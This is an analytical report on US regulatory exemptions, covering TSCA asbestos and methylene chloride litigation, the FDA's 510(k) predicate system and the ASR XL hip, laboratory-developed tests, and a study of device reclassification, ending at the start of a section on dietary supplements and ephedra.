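In December 2016 the EPA chose asbestos as one of the first ten chemicals to evaluate. It issued a scope document in 2017 and a draft evaluation in March 2020 (EPA, 2021). In late 2019 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled that the agency should not have excluded "legacy uses", such as asbestos already installed in buildings. The EPA then split the work in two and dealt first with chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos fibre known to enter the country (Bloomberg Law, *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit*, 2026).

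The final rule, issued in March 2024, bans chrysotile in gaskets, oilfield brake blocks, replacement vehicle brakes, and the diaphragms used in some chlorine plants. The deadlines range from months to years. The rule is far narrower than the 1989 one because it covers only the uses that remained. It does not address asbestos already in buildings, and it cannot undo the exposure of workers who have already breathed the dust.

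Industry and health groups both sued over the EPA's asbestos ban. Chemical industry trade associations argued that it went too far, while public health and firefighters' groups wanted the agency to ban more types of fibre and more uses. The United Steelworkers union objected that the EPA had given interim protection to workers in titanium dioxide plants but not to others who handle asbestos gaskets.

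In June 2025 the EPA, under the Trump administration, asked the court to pause the case while it considered rewriting the rule, which it thought could take up to 30 months, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. It dropped the plan the next month and defended the ban. By May 2026 the industry had given up one of its three claims because the companies concerned were already complying.

On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, finding that none of the challengers had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitles them to sue. The trade associations had spent barely a sentence on the question and had not shown which companies were their members. The union had not named any affected workers. The health groups had filed evidence on time, but the judges thought the firefighters' claim of increased risk was too speculative.

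Gelman calls this the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. But the judges did not address whether the EPA had proved its case, and the ban might have fared worse if the trade associations had filed a list of their members with their opening brief. The reversal lag was 51 years, even counting only from the 1973 verdict.

### The methylene chloride ruling

Two months earlier, other judges of the same court had decided a similar case on its merits. The case concerned methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers and adhesives. Its vapour can kill. In 2020, during the first Trump administration, the EPA found that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk in 47 of 53 uses (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). The agency's 2024 rule banned 40 of the 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls.

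On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the court struck down the EPA's methylene chloride rule and the finding of risk behind it. The judges held that the EPA must show an unreasonable risk for each use and could not reach one conclusion about the chemical as a whole (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). They also rejected the agency's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment, finding no substantial evidence for it. In a campaign group's response, *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*, Hitchcock (2026) counts 12 years of lost work.

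Congress had removed the ladder, but the EPA still had to prove its case in detail, and the court read "substantial evidence" strictly. In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson (2026) expects the ruling to have far-reaching effects on how the agency regulates chemicals. Courts can also use the standard to reject a rule for being too weak. The Ninth Circuit sent back the EPA's rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving some kinds of exposure unregulated.

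The methylene chloride case, *East Fork*, was the first in which a court reviewed a rule made under the full 2016 process, so courts have only begun to define the legal test that replaced the one from 1991. The judges in the asbestos case declined to say what *East Fork* would mean for later challenges.

### Proposals to change the law again

The EPA has been moving towards narrower evaluations. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes a proposal that would let the agency leave out uses and exposures it thought unlikely to create an unreasonable risk. This would save time, but the EPA would be deciding that a use was probably safe before fully evaluating the chemical.

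Early in 2026 both houses of Congress held hearings on draft amendments to TSCA, with the Senate's focused on new chemicals. Congress then put the amendments off as the midterm elections approached, and extended the EPA's power to charge companies fees under the Act only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Democrats won both houses in November. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the outgoing Congress may still renew the fees because they bring in revenue, but is unlikely to make larger changes to the Act.

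## Medical devices and laboratory tests left outside full review, 1976 to 2025

In May 1976, five months before it grandfathered existing chemicals, Congress did the same for medical devices. The Medical Device Amendments gave the FDA power to review devices before sale but let those already on the market stay there. Unlike the chemicals law, they also let in new devices, through a process called 510(k), as equivalents of old ones that nobody had ever reviewed. The FDA chose not to apply the new law to diagnostic tests that laboratories designed themselves. In 2024 the agency tried to end that policy, but a federal court ruled that it had no power to regulate the tests.

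### How new devices inherit an old exemption

The Amendments sort devices into three classes by risk. A toothbrush belongs in class I and an infusion pump in class II. Class III is for devices that sustain life or could seriously injure a patient, when the FDA does not know enough about them to rely on lighter controls. Congress meant class III devices to go through premarket approval.

The FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024) explains that a device first sold after 28 May 1976 automatically falls into class III and needs premarket approval, unless the FDA moves it to a lower class or finds it substantially equivalent to a predicate device that does not itself need premarket approval.

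Older devices served as the predicates for new ones. The FDA had to classify the older devices type by type, and until it required premarket approval for a type, companies could market even class III devices of that type through 510(k) (FDA, 2012). The Supreme Court explained in *Lohr* that Congress allowed this so that makers of older devices would not have the market to themselves while their competitors went through premarket approval, and so that improvements would reach patients sooner.

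The arrangement for class III devices was meant to be temporary, and in 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for ending it. In December 2012, 19 types of class III device could still reach patients through 510(k), according to *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013).

In February 2012 Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, said the law required the agency to accept an eligible predicate unless the agency or a court had ordered the older device off the market. The professional society RAPS reported his remarks in *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). A faulty product that its maker withdrew voluntarily could therefore still be used as a predicate. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a recalled predicate.

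### The ancestry of a hip implant

In a hip replacement, the surgeon replaces the ball at the top of the thigh bone and the socket it turns in. In a metal-on-metal hip, both surfaces are metal. These implants became popular in the 1990s, especially for young and active patients, because they were expected to wear less and dislocate less often. Surgeons implanted more than a million worldwide, according to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*.

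In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a hip implant made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, without requiring a clinical study. DePuy argued that the implant was equivalent to earlier devices because its surface, metal-on-metal joint and ball size each resembled a feature of some earlier device. But the ball was larger than the earlier ones, and no earlier device had combined all three features. Ardaugh and colleagues call this kind of comparison a "split predicate".

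In FDA records, the ASR XL's predicates, the predicates of those, and so on form a chain of 95 devices spanning more than five decades. The chain includes 52 socket components and 15 balls and sleeves. It ends with three metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had used before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Their makers had discontinued all three long before 2008, because patients with them needed repeat operations far more often than patients with other hips.

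Nobody in this chain had to show that a metal-on-metal hip was safe. The original three were not reviewed because they were already on sale in 1976, and each later maker only had to show that its hip matched an earlier one. The FDA could have judged every step correctly and still cleared the ASR XL, because the law required it to compare the new hip with those earlier ones, not with the better hips that surgeons were using by 2008.

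The warning came first from Australia's national registry of joint replacements, which tracks how often each model needs revision surgery to repair or replace it. *Framing the failure of medical implants* dates the registry's first reports of high revision rates for the ASR to 2007, a year before the American clearance. Those reports probably concerned an earlier version that resurfaces the hip joint. In September 2008, two months after the clearance, the registry reported a high rate for the XL. DePuy withdrew it in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the five-year revision rate at about 13%, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements, and DePuy recalled the implant worldwide.

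Patients often noticed unexplained pain first. The hip's two metal surfaces had worn against each other and released tiny particles, which can inflame the tissue around the joint. Blood tests sometimes showed that a hip was failing in someone who had no symptoms. Rita Redberg, one of the three researchers, warned in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that repeat operations can leave patients in wheelchairs or kill them.

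Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have caught the problem, since excess revisions appeared in the Australian data after nine months. A trial that followed several hundred patients for years might plausibly have done so. A small, short trial could easily have missed it, because the gap in revision rates between the ASR and other hips widened with time. The registry had the advantage of counting nearly every patient.

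Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) records that in May 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to run postmarket studies. The FDA did not require premarket approval for these hips until 2016, about eight years after the Australian report on the ASR XL. By then the "temporary" arrangement had lasted 40 years.

### Surgical mesh

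Surgeons implant mesh to support weakened tissue, as in hernia repair. They also used it to treat prolapse, in which pelvic organs drop and press into the vagina. Mesh for this purpose reached the market through 510(k) as a class II device. After many women reported serious injuries, the FDA moved mesh for vaginal repair of prolapse into class III in 2016, so its makers had to apply for premarket approval. In 2019 the agency found their evidence insufficient and ordered them to stop selling it.

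This reversal worked because it moved the burden of proof to the manufacturers. But the order covered only one use of mesh, and other uses stayed under the lighter review.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate, but that predicate had its own, and so on for an average of seven generations. The median mesh had 33 ancestors, and one had 165. The researchers found 771 predicates, of which only 400 were different devices, so many meshes shared the same ancestors and would share their faults. In 128 cases the researchers could not trace the ancestry further because the FDA's public records did not identify the predicate.

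### Counting recalls

Recalls seem like an obvious way to test whether the lighter route lets through more dangerous devices. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) covers the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA thought the device could cause serious health problems or death. The last column below gives Shapiro's estimate of how many devices use each route.

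| Route | High-risk recalls | Share of recalls | Share of devices needing review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | 21 | 19% | About 2% |
| 510(k) clearance | 80 | 71% | About 98% |
| Exempt from review | 8 | 7% | Not applicable |

Zuckerman and colleagues stressed that 78% of the recalled devices had been cleared through 510(k) or had needed no review, and concluded that the system needed reform. Zuckerman (2011) told a Senate committee that an accompanying editorial by Rita Redberg, the journal's editor, supported the analysis.

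The 71% figure is weak evidence of the risk of a 510(k) device, because nearly all reviewed devices take that route. After adjusting for each route's share of devices, a device with premarket approval is about 13 times as likely to appear on the list as a 510(k) device. HMP Global Learning Network's summary of the study puts the share going through premarket approval at 1%, which would double the ratio.

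But we can't conclude from the new ratio that 510(k) devices are safer either. The FDA requires premarket approval for a mechanical heart valve because a failure may kill the patient, so one would expect serious recalls to be more common among devices that go through that process. The denominators are also rough, because they count devices that entered the market in a given period, while a recalled device may have entered many years earlier. And each recall counts once, whether the device is in a hundred patients or a hundred thousand.

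The study supports a narrower criticism of 510(k), which Congress designed mainly for low and moderate risks. In five years, 80 devices that had come through it were recalled for faults that could kill or seriously harm someone. Of the 35 recalled cardiovascular devices, 23 had come through 510(k). Device types that the FDA deliberately moved to a lighter class give better evidence on whether fuller review would have stopped the recalled devices.

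### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health, reported on whether 510(k), after 35 years of use, protected patients optimally and promoted useful innovation. Its report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, concluded that a test of equivalence to older devices could not be turned into a test of safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing 510(k).

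Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter device rules, reported that device makers spent $33.3 million on lobbying in 2011 and that at least 225 industry lobbyists worked on device regulation in the second half of that year, 107 of them former federal employees. The group tied this campaign to bills that it said would weaken patient protection. By its figures, the industry had already averaged about $31 million a year from 2007 to 2010, so the 2011 spending was not a sudden response to the Institute.

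The case for keeping 510(k) is stronger than those figures suggest. Shapiro points out that the predicate must have the same intended use, and that the FDA refuses clearance if the new technology raises different questions of safety or effectiveness. For an infusion pump with a long and well-documented record, a reviewer can learn a good deal from this comparison with little effort. The argument is weaker for an implant like the ASR XL, whose predecessors had performed badly.

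KFF Health News' *Study* quotes an NPR report that the FDA lacked the staff and budget for full premarket reviews of most new devices, which also favoured the use of 510(k).

Congress kept the route. In 2012 it passed a law with provisions that could help the FDA close the loophole for recalled predicates, though RAPS notes that they were less direct than the fix Representative Ed Markey and others had wanted. The law also did not provide for the public database that advocates had requested, which would have listed withdrawn devices and the reason for each withdrawal.

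### Tests that laboratories make themselves

Laboratories can buy diagnostic test kits from companies, or they can design and make their own tests and run them on site. The FDA calls tests made and used this way laboratory-developed tests. From 1976 the agency generally did not enforce the device rules against these tests, so most needed no premarket review, and the laboratories did not have to register them or report injuries to the FDA.

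Leaving these tests outside full review was reasonable in 1976. Hospital laboratories made most of them in small numbers for local patients, often for rare diseases. Specialists did the work by hand, and the doctors who read the results usually worked at the institution treating the patient.

By 2024 large companies were collecting samples from all over the country and testing them in central laboratories with complex instruments and software. Doctors used the results to diagnose cancer and heart disease and to choose treatments. In its economic analysis, the FDA estimated that 1,181 laboratories offered 79,114 tests and would add about 10,013 a year (cited in Papagiannopoulos, *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*).

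Laboratories must meet federal standards under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which cover matters such as staff qualifications, quality control and inspections. CLIA doesn't cover clinical validity, meaning how accurately a test identifies or predicts a patient's condition. A laboratory could therefore comply with CLIA while selling a cancer test that accurately measures a protein unrelated to cancer.

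The FDA cited evidence that some of these tests were poor. New York State, which reviews the tests itself, was unable to approve over half of the laboratories' original applications because of problems such as design flaws and inadequate validation data. In a comparison with an FDA-authorised test, only 7 of 19 laboratories reported every genetic variant correctly. Critics reanalysed the data and raised the number to 8. This is good evidence that bad tests existed, but it doesn't show how many patients they harmed. The FDA admitted that nobody had a reliable inventory of the tests on sale.

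Reports from several manufacturers showed that high doses of biotin, a common vitamin supplement, could distort certain blood tests. The FDA looked up the affected products in its database and got manufacturers to redesign them. It could not do the same for tests that laboratories had developed themselves, because those were not in the database. In 2024, the FDA said that some laboratories might still be using tests with the same fault.

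### Thirty years of attempts, and a rule

The FDA first suggested in a 1992 draft that it had authority over laboratory-developed tests. Laboratories objected, and the agency dropped the draft and assured them that it did not intend to use that authority routinely. In 2010 it said it was reconsidering, and in 2014 it proposed to phase in regulation over nine years. In 2016 the House Appropriations Committee told the agency to suspend the work and help Congress write a law instead. The FDA gave up the proposal in January 2017.

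Congress considered two rival bills but passed neither, although both came back in later sessions. The VALID Act would have created a separate review route for diagnostic tests, and the VITAL Act would have left laboratories' own tests under CLIA. In March 2024, Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, complained that this was "the sixth year" Congress had been grappling with VALID, according to Medtech Insight's *It's Official*.

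In May 2024 the FDA acted on its own, adding the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products. It also announced that it would end its general policy of non-enforcement over four years. Laboratories would have begun reporting injuries after one year and registering their tests after two. Premarket review would have started after three and a half years for high-risk tests and after four for the rest. The FDA estimated the benefits at about $3.5 billion a year and the costs at $1.3 billion, with wide ranges around both.

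Even this rule had a grandfather clause, which exempted tests already on sale from premarket review unless the laboratory changed them significantly. The FDA feared that patients would otherwise lose tests they relied on. It also continued to excuse tests that New York had approved, some tests for unmet needs, and simple manual tests of the kind used in 1976. Diana Zuckerman, the recall study's first author, supported the rule but objected that some existing tests were "dangerously inaccurate", according to the National Center for Health Research's *FDA Brings Lab Tests Under Its Oversight*. Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician, opposed the rule, arguing that it would raise costs and reduce access to essential tests.

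### The Texas ruling

The American Clinical Laboratory Association, whose members include Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp, sued within weeks of the rule. A society of molecular pathologists also sued, and the court combined the two cases. On 31 March 2025, five weeks before the first requirements were due to start, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the rule nationwide.

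The law's definition of a device lists "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine" and other similar articles. The judge held that these are all physical objects, whereas a laboratory test is a professional service that uses them. He reasoned that a radiologist relies on a device to read an X-ray, but the reading is not itself a device. He added that Congress would have had little reason to pass CLIA in 1988 if the FDA had already had authority over the same tests for twelve years.

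The FDA had replied that a test's chemicals and instruments work together as a physical system, whoever assembles it, and that CLIA covers how well a laboratory performs a test, while device law covers whether the test was well designed. The judge accepted that a packaged test kit is a device, so on his reading two tests with the same chemistry can fall under different laws depending on whether a company ships a kit or a laboratory assembles the test itself.

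The government did not appeal, and on 19 September 2025 the FDA removed the ten words from its regulations. In *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), the agency reversed its earlier estimates of the rule's benefits and costs, calculating that losing the rule would mean $3.7 billion a year in forgone benefits and $1.4 billion in saved costs. It cautioned that the uncertainty ranges overlapped and that it had not measured any effect on innovation.

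### Why the FDA could not take its policy back

Enforcement discretion is in principle the easiest exemption to end, because the agency can just start enforcing. The FDA always reserved the right to do so, but it held back for 48 years, and in that time an industry grew up that had never had to comply. The judge wrote that if the FDA was right, tens of thousands of professionals had worked for decades in "open and direct violation of the law", protected from prosecution only by the agency's goodwill. He found that implausible and took it as a sign that the FDA had misread the statute.

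Congress's inaction also counted against the FDA. The agency had held back in 2017 to let legislators act, and the laboratories then argued in court that Congress had repeatedly considered giving the FDA the power and declined. They could also point to a 2020 memorandum in which the federal health department's own lawyers doubted the FDA's authority.

The FDA may have lost because it acted too late. Until 2024, courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* the month after the laboratories sued. Papagiannopoulos suggests that the FDA might have won under the old approach, in which case finishing the 2014 proposal would have given it a much better chance. But the judge thought the statute was clear. If he was right, the FDA never had the power it was declining to use, and it would have lost even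 if it had acted earlier.

Either way, the exemption was hard to remove. FDA officials had wanted to narrow it since at least 2010 and had evidence of bad tests, but one district judge's ruling, which was not appealed, kept it in place. Papagiannopoulos thinks companies may also use the distinction between devices and services in disputes over diagnostic software and AI. No federal rule now requires evidence of clinical validity for most laboratory-developed tests, and the FDA would probably need a new statute to impose one.

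## Device types moved to lighter review, and what a study measured, 1980 to 2015

The FDA left laboratory tests alone for decades without first deciding that they were safe enough. For many ordinary device types, however, it looked at the record, concluded that less review was needed, and moved the type to a lower class or excused it from 510(k). These decisions provide the best evidence that an exemption can be harmless or even make products safer.

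In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers (2025) studied the FDA's decisions between 1980 and 2015 to move device types to lighter review. After the FDA exempted low-risk types from 510(k) review, reports of serious injury fell relative to similar devices, more firms entered and prices dropped. After it moved riskier types from premarket approval to 510(k), innovation rose sharply, but injuries may have risen too. There is fairly good evidence that the low-risk exemptions did no detectable harm, but much weaker evidence that they improved safety.

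### How the FDA chose the devices

All devices, including those in class I, must meet general controls, such as good manufacturing practice and the reporting of serious injuries. Class II devices must also meet special controls, such as performance standards or patient registries, and usually need 510(k) clearance. Class III devices need premarket approval as well. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies in which the average cost of dealing with the FDA was $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for one with premarket approval.

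The FDA moved devices from class III to class II one type at a time, often slowly. In the 1980s it concluded that daily-wear soft contact lenses were safe enough to move, but the key data were in manufacturers' confidential applications, and the agency took about ten years to announce the change. Extended-wear lenses stayed in class III.

In the 1990s the agency released class II types in large batches, with the help of a scoring formula called the Device Priority Model. FDA's *Proposed Reclassification and Exemption From Premarket Notification for Certain Classified Devices* (1995) gives the weights:

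Score = 0.38 × deaths + 0.30 × serious injuries + 0.12 × less serious injuries + 0.08 × frequency of use + 0.08 × health benefit + 0.04 × effectiveness

Each factor received a score of 0, 50 or 100. More deaths or injuries meant more points, but for the last three factors lower values earned more points, so a rarely used device with little benefit scored higher. The FDA reasoned that if two devices cause the same number of deaths, the one that doctors use less is more dangerous per use. A device with no reported harm could score at most 20, while frequent deaths alone added 38 points.

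The FDA's lowest risk tier covered devices that needed only a labelling check. The criteria were a score below 30, no reported deaths in the previous three years, and no more than ten injury reports in that time, though the FDA wrote "and/or" between the first two. It proposed to move 112 types from this tier into class I. It admitted that it had never issued a performance standard, although Congress had created class II in 1976 for devices that needed one. General controls had therefore managed the risks of these devices, apart from any that 510(k) review had caught.

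In January 1996, FDA moved 111 device types into class I and exempted them from 510(k) (*Medical Devices; Reclassification and Exemption From Premarket Notification for Certain Classified Devices*, 1996). It exempted another 62 types in *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification; Class II Devices* (1998), after Congress told it to list class II devices that no longer needed 510(k). The second batch formally stayed in class II, but Rogers counts both batches as moves from class II to class I.

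### How Rogers measured the effects

Injury reports grew for devices in general, so simply comparing counts before and after a move would mislead. Rogers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in reports for the moved devices with the change for similar devices that did not move. If yearly reports rise by one for a moved type and by three for its comparison types, the estimated effect of the move is two fewer reports a year.

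The FDA moved types in different years, which creates a trap. A careless comparison may use types that have already moved as if nothing had happened to them. Rogers avoided this by building a separate dataset for each move, containing the moved type and its comparison types, and then stacking the datasets together. The equation is, in words:

Outcome = device-type effect + year effect + β × moved + error

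"Moved" is 1 for a device type once it has moved to lighter review and 0 otherwise. Each dataset has its own device-type and year effects, and β is the estimated effect of the move.

The results depend on the choice of comparison types, so Rogers tried three groups. The preferred group matches each moved type with the two never-moved types whose averages over the previous five years were closest. The second uses devices for similar conditions, such as extended-wear lenses compared with daily-wear ones. The third consists of types that the FDA moved only after the study period, on the theory that they were nearly good enough to move earlier. Rogers found no sign that the moved types were already following a different trend before the moves.

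Rogers linked FDA submissions, about 9.7 million adverse-event reports, 1.2 million patents and insurance claims. The main analysis of moves from class III to class II includes only 12 moves, all of which the FDA started itself. Manufacturers petitioned for others, and their patent filings jumped in the year the move was announced, which suggests that firms petition when they have a product ready to sell.

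### What changed after the moves

These are Rogers's main estimates, using the preferred comparison group:

| Outcome | Class III to class II | Class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | Up about 140% | Up 62%, but not statistically significant |
| New products submitted to the FDA | Up about 315% | No data, since exempt products need no submission |
| New firms | Up 600%, counted from FDA submissions | Up 72%, counted from patents |
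| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Yearly hospitalization reports | Up by about 3, from 0.25 | Down 61–71% relative to the expected level |

The innovation result for class III is the strongest. Patents rose under every comparison, and later patents cited the new ones more often. Firms with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions most. The 600% growth is real, but it started from only about one new firm every 14 years for each device type.

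Reports of hospitalizations rose after the same moves. The rise is statistically significant against the preferred comparison group but not against the other two. With another estimator, reported in an appendix, it is significant against all three. Rogers stated plainly in ProMarket in 2023 that hospitalizations had increased. The increase could come from wider use, since many more products were on sale. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to medical procedures, too few to check this explanation.

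In a rough cost-benefit estimate, Rogers calculates that moving a device type out of class III leads to about one extra death a year, with a range from slightly fewer deaths to 2.4 more. Rogers values the extra deaths at about $11 million and the new patents at $32 million. So even on the study's own figures, the case for these moves depends on accepting a possible increase in deaths in return for new products.

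For device types moved from class II to class I, the estimated effects on competition are sensitive to the methods used. The 72% rise in new firms disappears under a quasi-Poisson model, which is commonly used for counts. The reported 32% fall in prices is a change of 0.32 in the logarithm of the price, or a fall of about 27%. Rogers used a language model to match devices to procedures, and when professional medical coders did the matching instead, the fall was about 13%.

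The price finding also changed between versions. In the 2023 article, Rogers reported that prices fell roughly 35% after devices moved from class III to class II, but the current version shows no clear price change for that group.

### Whether injuries really fell

Before their release from 510(k), the low-risk types each averaged 0.14 hospitalization reports a year, or about one every seven years. Rogers's preferred estimate is that the release reduced this by 1.77 reports a year. Because a count cannot fall below zero, most of the estimated reduction reflects a rise in the comparison group that the released types did not share. The 61–71% reduction is also relative to the number of reports Rogers expected for the released types, given what happened to the comparison group.

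In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to the 2023 version, Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, pointed to a likely reason for such a rise. The FDA's database began including reports from hospitals and other health providers in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996, just as the agency was moving its first large batch of device types to lighter review. Fiedler argued that the difference between the groups under the old reporting system may be a poor guide to what it would have been under the new one. The groups' similar trends before 1996 also provide only limited reassurance, because there were so few reports to compare.

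In the 2025 version, Rogers accepts that the wider coverage probably contributed to the large relative declines, but offers further evidence that they were partly real. Serious reports from people other than manufacturers, which the 1996 change did not affect, also fell. Recalls of the released types were similar to the comparison group's until about seven years after release, then fell to roughly half that group's level. Recall data begin only in 2000, so nobody can check whether the two groups had similar numbers of recalls before the release. A fall that began seven years after release could also have other causes.

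Raw counts also don't account for how often doctors used each device. Rogers could adjust for this in only 15 of the 56 types released after 1996, and the decline was, if anything, clearer among them. But ten of the 15 are for blood tests, several of which measure the same protein or enzyme in different ways. Most of the others are things like hospital beds, mattresses and hot packs, so this check is weak evidence about the released devices in general.

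A 2015 release gives a cleaner test because the reporting system had been stable for years. *FDA Exempts 120 Medical Device Types from Most Regulation* (Gaffney, 2015) described the plan, though Rogers counts more than 200 types in the release. Rogers found no significant change in deaths, life-threatening events or hospitalizations, and no meaningful change in recalls for up to eight years. The number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years. This is the study's best evidence that the FDA can stop reviewing some well-understood devices before sale without visible harm, but it doesn't support the claim that doing so makes them safer.

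### Lawsuits as a substitute for review

Rogers attributes the difference between the 1990s and 2015 to liability. In the early 1990s, courts often held that 510(k) clearance protected a manufacturer from injury claims under state law. A company whose device left the 510(k) system lost that protection. In the model, Rogers assumes that a firm under review makes only the safety effort the FDA requires, because extra effort earns it nothing. Once people can sue, the firm keeps spending on safety until another dollar would save less than a dollar in expected damages. The threat of lawsuits can therefore produce a safer product if the required effort was low, and the Institute of Medicine's verdict on 510(k) gives some reason to think it was.

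The model also implies that small firms will respond less. A company with $5 million in assets that faces a $50 million claim can go bankrupt and lose only the $5 million, so it has less reason to prevent the worst accidents. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". Rogers found that after release, large firms were much more likely to patent safety features and had a larger drop in serious events than small firms. By 2015, most of the class II devices the FDA released were already open to lawsuits, so the model predicts that their release would not change safety, which matches what happened.

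The dates do not fit this account well. The Supreme Court decided *Lohr* in June 1996, five months after the first batch left 510(k). According to Rogers's 2023 slides, "virtually every court" had protected class II devices from injury suits before that year, and only class III kept the protection afterwards. The first batch would therefore have lost most of its protection within months even without the release, and the 1998 batch had already lost it. All 15 types that Rogers could adjust for use came from the 1998 batch, so the release can hardly have made them safer by newly exposing their makers to lawsuits, as their apparent safety gain might suggest.

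The finding about large and small firms is still hard to explain by reporting changes alone, and liability may well have made some companies more careful. Rogers takes the 2015 result as evidence against reporting bias, but it also fits the possibility that better reporting in the comparison group produced much of the earlier "improvement".

If lawsuits do replace review, how well they work depends on a victim's chance of identifying the product and collecting damages. Someone injured by a broken hospital bed knows what to sue over, but someone harmed by an undisclosed food ingredient does not. For small firms, Rogers suggests compulsory liability insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would check on safety and set conditions.

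The law professor Catherine Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, sees a different use for lawsuits. Suits by injured people bring out information about risks, which regulators can use to write better rules. Sharkey would rely on this most before a regulator knows enough to act. She would also apply it to AI products, and suits over chatbots have begun to test that idea. On this view liability works alongside a regulator, so an exemption that also weakened the regulator would waste much of the information lawsuits produce.

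### How old a device type needs to be

Rogers also asked when a device type is mature enough for lighter review. The study measures a type's age from its first published clinical study, patent or FDA submission to the year of the move, and relates that age to the change in the share of reports that involve serious events. Using the share reduces the distortion caused by the rapid spread of newer devices.

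On the study's fitted estimates, lighter review adds no risk for device types older than about 30 years that move from class III to class II, or older than about 63 years that move from class II to class I. More than 80% of current class III types are over 30 years old, and about a quarter of class II types are over 63. Rogers sees many of them as candidates for a lower class.

These ages are too uncertain to put in a rule. The class III line is fitted to 25 device types. The class II line is fitted to 293, but its slope is tiny and only weakly significant. When Rogers used counts of serious events instead of their share, a slope that steep would appear by chance about 29% of the time even if age made no difference. It is also odd that the riskier devices would need only half as long to mature.

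Metal-on-metal hips show why a device type's age is not enough to justify lighter review. Surgeons were using them in the 1960s, so the type was more than 30 years old when the FDA cleared the ASR XL, and much of what surgeons had learned about these hips by then was bad.

The FDA had also looked at the records of the devices in Rogers's study and judged them suitable for lighter review, and none of them sustained life. Many older types would not meet those conditions. Rogers therefore describes the results as applying to lower-risk types within a class. Fiedler thought the class III findings would probably not apply to other class III devices. He was somewhat more hopeful about class II, but asked why the FDA had originally classified the released devices differently from their supposed matches.

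### When a device loses its exemption

The FDA attached a condition to its releases that keeps unfamiliar products from using an exemption meant for familiar ones. It explained in 1995 that it could not anticipate every change to a device, so it based each exemption on the "existing and reasonably foreseeable characteristics" of devices already on sale. The current wording, in the federal regulations published on eCFR under the heading "limitations of exemptions", covers both class I and class II. A maker must go back to 510(k) in either of two cases:

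- The device has a new intended use, such as a different medical purpose, or use by lay people when only professionals used the earlier ones.
- The device works by a different fundamental technology. The FDA's example is a surgical instrument that cuts with a laser beam instead of a metal blade.

This would stop a company from presenting a new kind of machine as an old one, but it would be less useful against gradual change. If metal-on-metal hips had been exempt, the ASR XL's larger ball would probably not have counted as a new use or a new fundamental technology.

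The FDA can set tighter limits for particular devices. In February 2026 it proposed exempting 24 more kinds of class II device, 11 of them only within stated bounds (FDA 2026). An electronic stethoscope would be exempt if it only amplifies, filters and transfers sound, but one with an algorithm or a diagnostic output, such as heart murmur detection, would still need clearance. A powered breast pump would not be exempt if it had a battery, an app or a wireless connection, or if its suction reached 250 mmHg. Numerical limits like this one can catch gradual change that the general clause would miss. The FDA also plans to give exempt versions their own product codes to distinguish them from versions that still need clearance.

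The maker makes the first judgment about whether its device has crossed a limit, much as a food company does with GRAS. Unlike with GRAS, outsiders can check that judgment against written limits and earlier FDA decisions. FDA Law Blog's *510(k) Exemption*, written by lawyers who advise device companies, explains that once one device has crossed a limit and needs clearance, similar devices need it too. Makers can also look at what the FDA cleared after granting an exemption to see which changes it thought went too far.

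For diagnostic tests, the regulations also list particular uses that always require a 510(k), according to an FDA Law Blog follow-up. AdvaMed (2026), the device industry's trade association, objects that this denies the exemption to whole categories of tests regardless of each product's risk, when Congress wanted devices classified by their individual risk. Some low-risk tests probably do need a 510(k) as a result. But the FDA would have to review each test to judge it individually, and the exemption exists to avoid that review.

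## Dietary supplements since 1994 and the ban on ephedra

Congress exempted dietary supplements in 1994 as a single category, from vitamins to herbal stimulants, whereas the FDA exempted low-risk device types in batches after checking how often each type had hurt people. Companies sold one of the stimulants, ephedra, for weight loss and energy. The FDA began receiving reports of harm from ephedra in the early 1990s and banned it in 2004. It was the first supplement the agency banned, and all the others remained exempt.

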